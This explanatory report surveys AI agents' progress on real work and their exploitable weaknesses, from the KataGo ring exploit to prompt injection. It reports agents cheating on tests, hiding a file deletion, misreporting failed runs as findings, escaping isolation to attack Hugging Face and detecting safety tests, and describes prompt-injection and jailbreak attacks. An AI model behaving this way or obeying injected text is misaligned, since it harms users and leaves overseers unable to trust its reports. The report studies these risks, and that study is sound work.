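OpenAI's finding can be reconciled with the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which models that couldn't reason did better after the researchers removed their history. Each turn of that task needed only the running total, and the history was full of errors. In a puzzle game, however, an agent's earlier reasoning may contain everything it has learned about the rules. A good harness has to keep what the agent has learned and remove the mistakes that would mislead it.

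A capable model can build some of the tools it needs for long plans. In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs, and it made a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict where the guards would go and a third to check its predictions against what happened. These were its own versions of the lookahead that Wang, Wu and colleagues added to their agents and of the error-checking that makes long plans possible. The human testers had no such tools, so their results aren't a fair baseline for Astra's results in this harness.

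ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite end, whereas a business plan can change for months, and nobody may be able to tell early on whether it is working. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. But the games show how quickly some weaknesses can disappear. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without retraining the model, so a better harness may be enough to fix a weakness that seems to belong to a generation of models.

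## How far do agents fall short of professionals in real work?

A computer can score puzzle games and most software tests, but in ordinary jobs a client or an employer decides whether the work is good enough. By that standard, the best agents of 2026 still fail most of the time, though they are improving quickly.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals did for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

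When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
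| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the last three models also had a better harness. They could operate a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and they had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent, the critic, reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center found that the critic improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

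The agents' work often looks better than it is. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs that held the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was bare and misshapen. The Center presents three of Fable 5's projects in detail and concludes that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

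The highest share of projects on which an agent matched the professionals rose by about 13 percentage points in roughly eight months. If it kept gaining points at that pace, it would reach 50% in spring 2028, or in early 2027 if the log-odds kept rising steadily instead. Neither date is a reliable forecast, because the better harness contributed to the gain.

METR's time horizon doesn't work for these projects, because the agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer, and if anything did slightly better. They could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

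### An AI judge that was too lenient

Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
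|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15, so people must have rejected at least 28 of the 43. The judge still ranked the models in the right order, so it can help track progress, but its scores greatly exaggerate how much of the work is good enough.

The Center's explanation is that judging such work is itself hard. A judge has to open the files in the right program and know how to use it, which is one of the things agents are worst at. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom would fool any judge that didn't inspect the 3D model.

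### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested agents on its staff's everyday work, starting with an informal test in February 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave agents three of his own tasks, which he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's.
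- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results that Ho supplied. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, and still thought it would be easier to start again from scratch.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of a finished article into Epoch's newsletter software, then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

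Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. He based his forecast for the website partly on expecting METR's time horizon to reach about a day by the end of 2026. The horizon reached a working week, so that forecast may be too cautious.

Epoch ran a larger test in October. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results against a list of requirements for each task, which set out the standards it applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

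Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The 65% figure doesn't mean that AI was 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. They did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

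GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

One reader of the post saw a similar pattern in the early results of the Remote Labor Index. According to the reader, 45.6% of the failures were due to work below a professional standard, and another 35.7% were due to incomplete or malformed files.

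Epoch also removed a task that AI had mastered. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks makes changes in the average score hard to interpret. If Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that AI can do, the score could stay well below 100% even while AI takes over more of the staff's work.

In November Epoch tested six models again, including the two that lead its capabilities index. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

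### METR's judgement tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added some judgement tasks to METR's usual software work. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff scored the designs.

Press accounts differ on how badly this went. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a weaker claim because a researcher can learn from a design without adopting it. Both accounts report that METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably this bar is lower than the standard a design has to meet before the staff would run it, which would explain how newer models could reach the bar without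 producing a design METR wanted to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task is probably the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to assess Opus 5.5 in September. Unlike many of the other results, this one includes a human comparison. But if METR scores models by their agreement with human ratings, a model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

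METR saw the same contrast in its assessments of individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

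METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update, expects such trends to stay hard to establish.

### What the failures have in common

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises interviews with experts about what stops AI from automating most intellectual work. Most of them think that larger language models will eventually be enough for this, so these experts aren't dismissing the technology. Several of the weaknesses they named also appear in the tests above.

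One possible reason agents fall short is that they have trouble when nobody has spelled out the goal. A proof has to establish a stated theorem, but a designer asked for "a clear chart in our style" has to work out what to leave out. Mythos 5 went wrong when it had to decide what would count as success. METR's test designs pose the same difficulty, because a test's usefulness depends on what researchers already know and what they will want to measure next.

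Feedback on such work is also slow. AISI points out that the effects of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace back to it. Developers therefore have little feedback to train on, and an agent midway through a project has no sign that it has chosen badly.

Agents also fall short because they lack context. Ho blamed some of the problems with his article on how little Claude knew about his preferences. A colleague would have learned these over months, but Ho had to explain them in comments, and Claude would need to be told them again next time unless someone saved them. Some of AISI's experts think AI can't automate most intellectual work until models can keep learning from experience after release, which current models have no natural way to do.

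Poor checking may do the most damage, because it lets every other kind of mistake reach the client. GPT-6 Astra missed its own error even though more than a fifth of the answers were blank. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because it found that agents are too optimistic about their own work. But an AI critic probably misses many of the same faults as the AI judge, which accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. The critic can help with faults it is able to detect, such as a missing file.

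These weaknesses are harder to spot than those of older models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. It still falls well behind people in important areas, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem.

Parts of AISI's account are already out of date. It projects that AI will complete month-long software tasks by 2030, but at the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon would reach a month by mid-2027. Most of AISI's experts also considered a lack of original scientific insight a major weakness, but that view is hard to defend for mathematics after the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

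### Would people pass?

An automation rate of 100% is an unfairly high target on the Remote Labor Index. If a second, equally good freelancer redid every project, and the evaluators always preferred one version to the other, the second freelancer would match the standard only half the time. Ties would raise that figure, but not to 100%. So an automation rate of 15.8% is closer to human performance than it looks, though still far from it.

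Epoch's standard may be demanding in a similar way. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on his own drafts, so a good employee's first version might also miss some of the requirements. METR's result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of its own researchers' ideas for tests survive the same review. People often fail at long technical tasks too, and METR's professionals failed about half of the 90-minute ones.

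But strict grading can't explain all of the shortfall, because invented footnotes, a faked picture and an experiment with a fifth of its answers blank would be unacceptable from anyone. When the Center compared a machine's grading with people's, the machine graded too generously.

A test's design can matter far more than how strict its graders are. Ho reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic tasks from many occupations. The same model matched professionals on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Ho argues that GDPval has to use tidy, self-contained tasks so that people can run it quickly and often. The Remote Labor Index includes more of the work around such tasks, like navigating unfamiliar software and delivering a complete set of working files. GPT-5.2's GDPval result was therefore a poor guide to how much of a whole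 project it could do, and the economic effects of AI were still small when Ho wrote in February.

The strongest reason to expect the gap to shrink is that agents are getting better at using computers. Ho cites a METR finding that agents' time horizons for work on a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, but were growing about as fast. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes. Better computer use should help agents produce work and inspect it. It would improve their judgement less, since an agent can operate a drawing program perfectly and still make a cluttered chart.

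### The same models in mathematics

GPT-6 Astra met only 65% of the requirements on Epoch's office tasks. Yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch's capabilities index. This difference is hard to predict from how difficult people find the work, since few people could prove a famous conjecture, but most office workers would notice that a fifth of their data was missing.

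In mathematics, agents avoid most of the difficulties they have in offices. The problem states exactly what to prove, and most of the relevant knowledge is in print. Even a model that is usually wrong can be useful, because a computer can check its proofs. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can then identify. A client who received a single unchecked attempt would have a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof.

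Freelance work has no equivalent checker. Of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge accepted, at most 15, about a third, satisfied people. So an agent that made many more attempts and sent the client whatever that judge approved would still deliver mostly unacceptable work.

A computer game can offer the same advantages as mathematics, because the goal is clear and each run ends with a result. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level.

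Results in mathematics and office work are also counted differently. The famous proofs are AI's best results, on problems that people or companies chose to pursue, and nobody counts the failed attempts. The Remote Labor Index counts every project. Failures also matter more to a freelancer, who would soon run out of clients by satisfying only one in six, than to a mathematician, whose career is a success if it produces one great theorem.

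## Can a system stronger than any human be beaten by a simple trick?

An AI system can have a serious weakness even at a task where it is far better than people. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AI passed the best human players in 2017. Five years later, researchers beat the strongest public Go program with a trick that an ordinary amateur could have stopped.

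That program was KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. It learns by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead through promising sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the positions they lead to.
3. KataGo plays whole games against itself in this way.
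4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to what the search preferred, and its estimates get closer to who actually won.

By 2022 KataGo had trained on about 57 million games. Without any search it played like a weak professional. When it examined 512 positions per move, its estimated rating was over 600 Elo points above the top human's, which implies an expected score of about 97% against that player.

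### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program in much the same way, except that it played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could query that network but not read the network's internal values.

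The attacker began with a random network and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played an early, weak version. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger one. Later it played the newest version, which used more and more search.

The first trick it found was a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this one found a much deeper flaw. It also beat KataGo without the repair:

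| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but KataGo evaluates the positions it reaches with the same faulty network. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

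Training the attacker took the equivalent of about six years on one V100, a data-centre chip. That was at most 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

### A ring of stones

The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the weak group inside it. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring.

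Apart from this trick, the attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it. In a month on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about beginner level. So amateurs beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

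A match in July 2026 shows how large an advantage the trick gave. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean news report *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026). But he had a two-stone head start and more time, because people can't compete with the top programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* explains. Shin apparently didn't use the trick. With it, Pelrine could give the program a nine-stone head start and still win, though the comparison is rough because he played an older version.

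### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating describes how a program does against the opponents it usually meets. Let w(o) be the share of games it wins against opponent o, and q(o) the share of its games that are against that opponent. Then

average strength = Σ q(o) w(o)

worst-case strength = min w(o)

Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against anyone who knows a certain trick. If one opponent in 10,000 knows it, the program still wins 98.99% of its games overall, so its rating hardly changes. But its worst case is still 3%, which is the figure that matters against an opponent who knows the trick and wants to win.

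Self-play makes this kind of gap likely. To learn that a ring is in danger, KataGo has to play games in which someone captures one. But it plays against a copy of itself, which misjudges rings in the same way and so rarely tries to capture them. In theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops far short of that, and it can produce habits that work only against a player who shares them.

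KataGo had been public for three years, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. A system's long record without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety if nobody has seriously tried to make it fail.

The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the trick to question whether Go programs should be called superhuman. KataGo is better than every human in ordinary games. But if a superhuman Go program is one that no human can reliably beat by any legal means, the KataGo of 2022 was not superhuman, and AI had not finished crossing the human range in Go by 2017.

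### Three attempts at a repair

The trick looks easy to block, since a person can explain the defence to a novice in a sentence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest one. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-written positions with a ring in them. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, which supports the idea that KataGo had lacked practice with rings.

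For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. By the end it lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

The third defence replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that this network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that the new program reached the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move.

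New attackers beat all three. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, with that used to train the defender.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
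| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had relatively little training, not because it was especially hard to beat.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. People hardly notice the difference and can defend against every version in the same way. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general rule. The attack in the first row was a new type. It led KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, when the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from capturing back.

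The defences did make attacks harder. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, the original KataGo lost 97% of games to its attacker, and the May 2024 version lost 75%. The attacker that won 81% of games in the fourth row won only 4% when the defender searched that many positions. Some of the newer tricks were also harder for people to use. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version when its search was turned off, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, says the attack needs more precision as search increases and is difficult for humans to learn.

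The nine rounds also made the defender weaker at ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from, a drop of about 115 Elo points. Running many more rounds would take a lot of computing power, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

Tseng and colleagues also proposed a standard that compares a program's worst play with ordinary human play. A program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a substantially better result by taking over during a game, even if an all-knowing observer chose the moment. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could stop the attacks practically every time.

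### Results since then

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that combines both designs (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024). On 24 of the original attacker's games, it cut the chance that the attack would work from 70% to 24%. But this tested an old attack, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well against old attacks and failed only when someone trained a new one.

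Both research teams that worked on the original attack suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two methods of this kind on another two-player game. The resulting programs were harder to exploit than programs trained without an opponent, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against every one of them.

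A program's ordinary results can reveal little about its worst case. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared card-game programs that were closely matched when they played each other. When each program faced an opponent trained to exploit it, their results were 28 points apart. The experiment trained only one such opponent for each program, so the exact gap is uncertain.

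Nobody appears to have published a Go program that is both superhuman and able to withstand newly trained attackers.

### From Go to general systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far above human level, and an attacker could only make legal moves. It had also trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. Most systems lack these advantages. A program that reads documents or drives a car meets a much wider range of inputs, and its training may include few or no deliberate attacks. If training left such a large gap in KataGo, it probably leaves gaps in other systems too. Image classifiers and language models do fail on inputs designed to fool them.

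But KataGo may also have been unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It learned by playing against itself, so its opponent shared its blind spots. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it is more likely to have come across a given trick, or at least an explanation of it.

A more important difference is that KataGo can't learn from a defeat. The researchers attacked a frozen program, so the ring would work as well in the thousandth game as in the first. A person who lost this way would try to work out what had happened. A general system could do the same, and unlike KataGo, it could read a one-sentence explanation of the defence. It could also write a program to check whether any of its groups was in danger, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

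This is a good reason to doubt that one trick would work on a general system indefinitely, but it could still work the first time. KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning until the ring was lost, and a general system with a similar blind spot might also discover it only by losing. A loss does little harm in a board game but could do a great deal in a break-in or a battle. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and the same trick could work on many of them before information about it reached the rest.

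The system would also have to draw the right lesson. KataGo trained on many examples of the ring and still wasn't prepared for variations on it. Language-model agents can reason about their mistakes in words, which should help, but they have often struggled to turn their reflections on a game into lasting improvements in play.

Pelrine could carry out the attack alone, but a computer needed about a million games against a copy of KataGo to find it. People facing a stronger AI might have no copy to practise on, and the AI's owners could limit how often outsiders query it. But secrecy isn't complete protection. The attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having trained against it. People have since used the ring by hand to beat several other Go programs, including one whose code is secret.

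The Go experiments show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a flaw that an amateur wouldn't, and that training on examples of the flaw may not remove it. They don't show that every superhuman system has such a flaw, or that its opponents could find one in time to use it.

A more direct test would be to take a general agent that plays Go at a superhuman level, beat it with the ring, and let it study the defeat. Researchers could then train new attackers against the improved agent. If it could resist them after a few losses, reasoning about its mistakes would have made it robust in a way that nine rounds of training did not make KataGo, and KataGo would be a poor model for the weaknesses of general AI.

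## Which exploitable weaknesses might an intermediate system keep?

KataGo plays only Go, so the worst its flaw can do is lose its users a game. An intermediate system would handle money, code and confidential messages, so people would have far more reason to look for its flaws. Fraudsters might try to make it pay a false invoice, and a competitor's AI system might try to get a better deal out of it. The people responsible for it might also need a flaw, to trick it into shutting down if it stopped obeying them.

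Criminals, rivals and an agent's owner can all exploit the same flaw. If the agent obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads, a criminal can insert a payment request, a rival can ask for the agent's lowest acceptable price, and the owner can order it to stop. Fixing the flaw protects the agent's customers but also removes the owner's last-resort way to stop it. The owner can find flaws more easily because it can practise on the model itself. KataGo's attackers also had that access, but few fraudsters would.

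An opponent could also exploit the trouble agents have at work with long plans and judgement, for example by drawing out a negotiation or keeping its terms vague. An agent that planned and judged well could still have other weaknesses.

### Following hostile text

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only information, so the model has to judge, and prompt injection exploits its mistakes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a public competition with prizes to measure how often this works. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and text inside a marketing email gets the agent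 to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

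1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hundred attempts would then have a 39% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and would almost certainly succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks. But a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, so an ordinary fraudster would probably do worse.

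The competition also made attacks easier than usual, because participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they got only one exchange with the agent, whereas a real attacker might work up to the harmful request gradually.

Gray Swan, the security startup behind the competition, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes results from a more recent contest, held that November, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This range is similar to the earlier one, but the two contests used different models and tasks, so the figures don't show a trend.

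People can also persuade a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI has found one for every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder. Its experts broke one leading system in 10 minutes, using a flaw that was already public. Breaking another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

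That is a fortyfold increase in effort, but it comes from two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives an example of this uneven protection, a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from AI models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of its attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least about $14,000. Breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and breaking Grok in its weakest subject cost only $24. A cost of $14,000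 would deter a petty criminal, but not a company or government with a lot to gain.

Developers can limit the damage without making models better at recognising hostile text, for example by building a harness that requires a person's approval before every payment. But an agent that ignored all instructions in documents would be useless for much of its work, since a software project's files often explain how to build and test it. The agent therefore still has to decide which instructions to trust, and attackers can keep testing those decisions.

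The weakness also seems to come from something developers share. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, because they have done so in AISI's own work.

### Being deceived about the situation

An agent knows about its surroundings only through the text and images that its harness passes on, so whoever controls these can give it a false picture of them. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a safety test that did this by having other language models simulate the entire setting of a cybersecurity exercise, including the results of everything the agent did. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This doesn't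 prove that it took the simulation for reality, since a model that suspected a test might have acted the same way.

There is clearer evidence that a false belief can misdirect capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. They worked hard to get past a check that didn't exist, because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. Nobody had planted this belief, but someone who could plant a similar one might make a rival waste a lot of effort.

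Simple deceptions may stop working as models improve. When AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests, it found a few in which a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. According to a December headline on *AI safety*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI finds that newer models detect safety tests more often. An agent that knows more about the world can spot more errors in a fake, and with internet access it can also compare sources.

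An agent's owner still has a great advantage over outsiders in deceiving it. The owner can supply everything the agent sees, restart it from the same point and try a different story each time. A fraudster usually controls only one document or website and can't erase the agent's memory of a failed attempt. Owners will therefore probably be able to exploit this weakness for longer than outsiders, unless the agent gets access to information its owner doesn't control.

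A more suspicious agent might mistake a real situation for a test and do harm, believing that nothing is at stake. If it recognises tests correctly, its owners lose a way of finding out how it behaves.

### Exploiting an agent's shortcuts

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so it can teach a model to look for shortcuts. An opponent could exploit this by setting up situations where the shortcut helps them. For example, a dishonest supplier could deliver software that passes a buyer's automatic tests but does nothing useful. A buying agent that had learned to treat passing tests as the goal would accept it.

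Gray Swan has measured how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary work. It tests each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

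The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
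| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rates suggest that developers can train most of this behaviour out of a model, at least for the kinds of shortcut that Gray Swan tests. Developers have a strong commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want agents that delete other people's files.

Other tests have produced higher rates, though on older models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation it ran. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

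Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

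Reward hacking may persist because developers train agents on harder tasks each year, and harder tasks make shortcuts more attractive relative to honest attempts. A low average rate of reward hacking gives limited protection against an opponent, as a high Go rating did, because the opponent can look for the rare situation in which the agent cheats and recreate it.

### Identical copies

A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, which can defeat a safeguard that would work with people. Suppose three reviewers must approve each payment, and each would fall for 10% of the tricks a fraudster might try. One trick in a thousand gets past all three if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they are copies of one model and make exactly the same mistakes. In practice, the figure for copies should be somewhere in between, because copies with different instructions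 or information can reach different answers.

Copies that share their work can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

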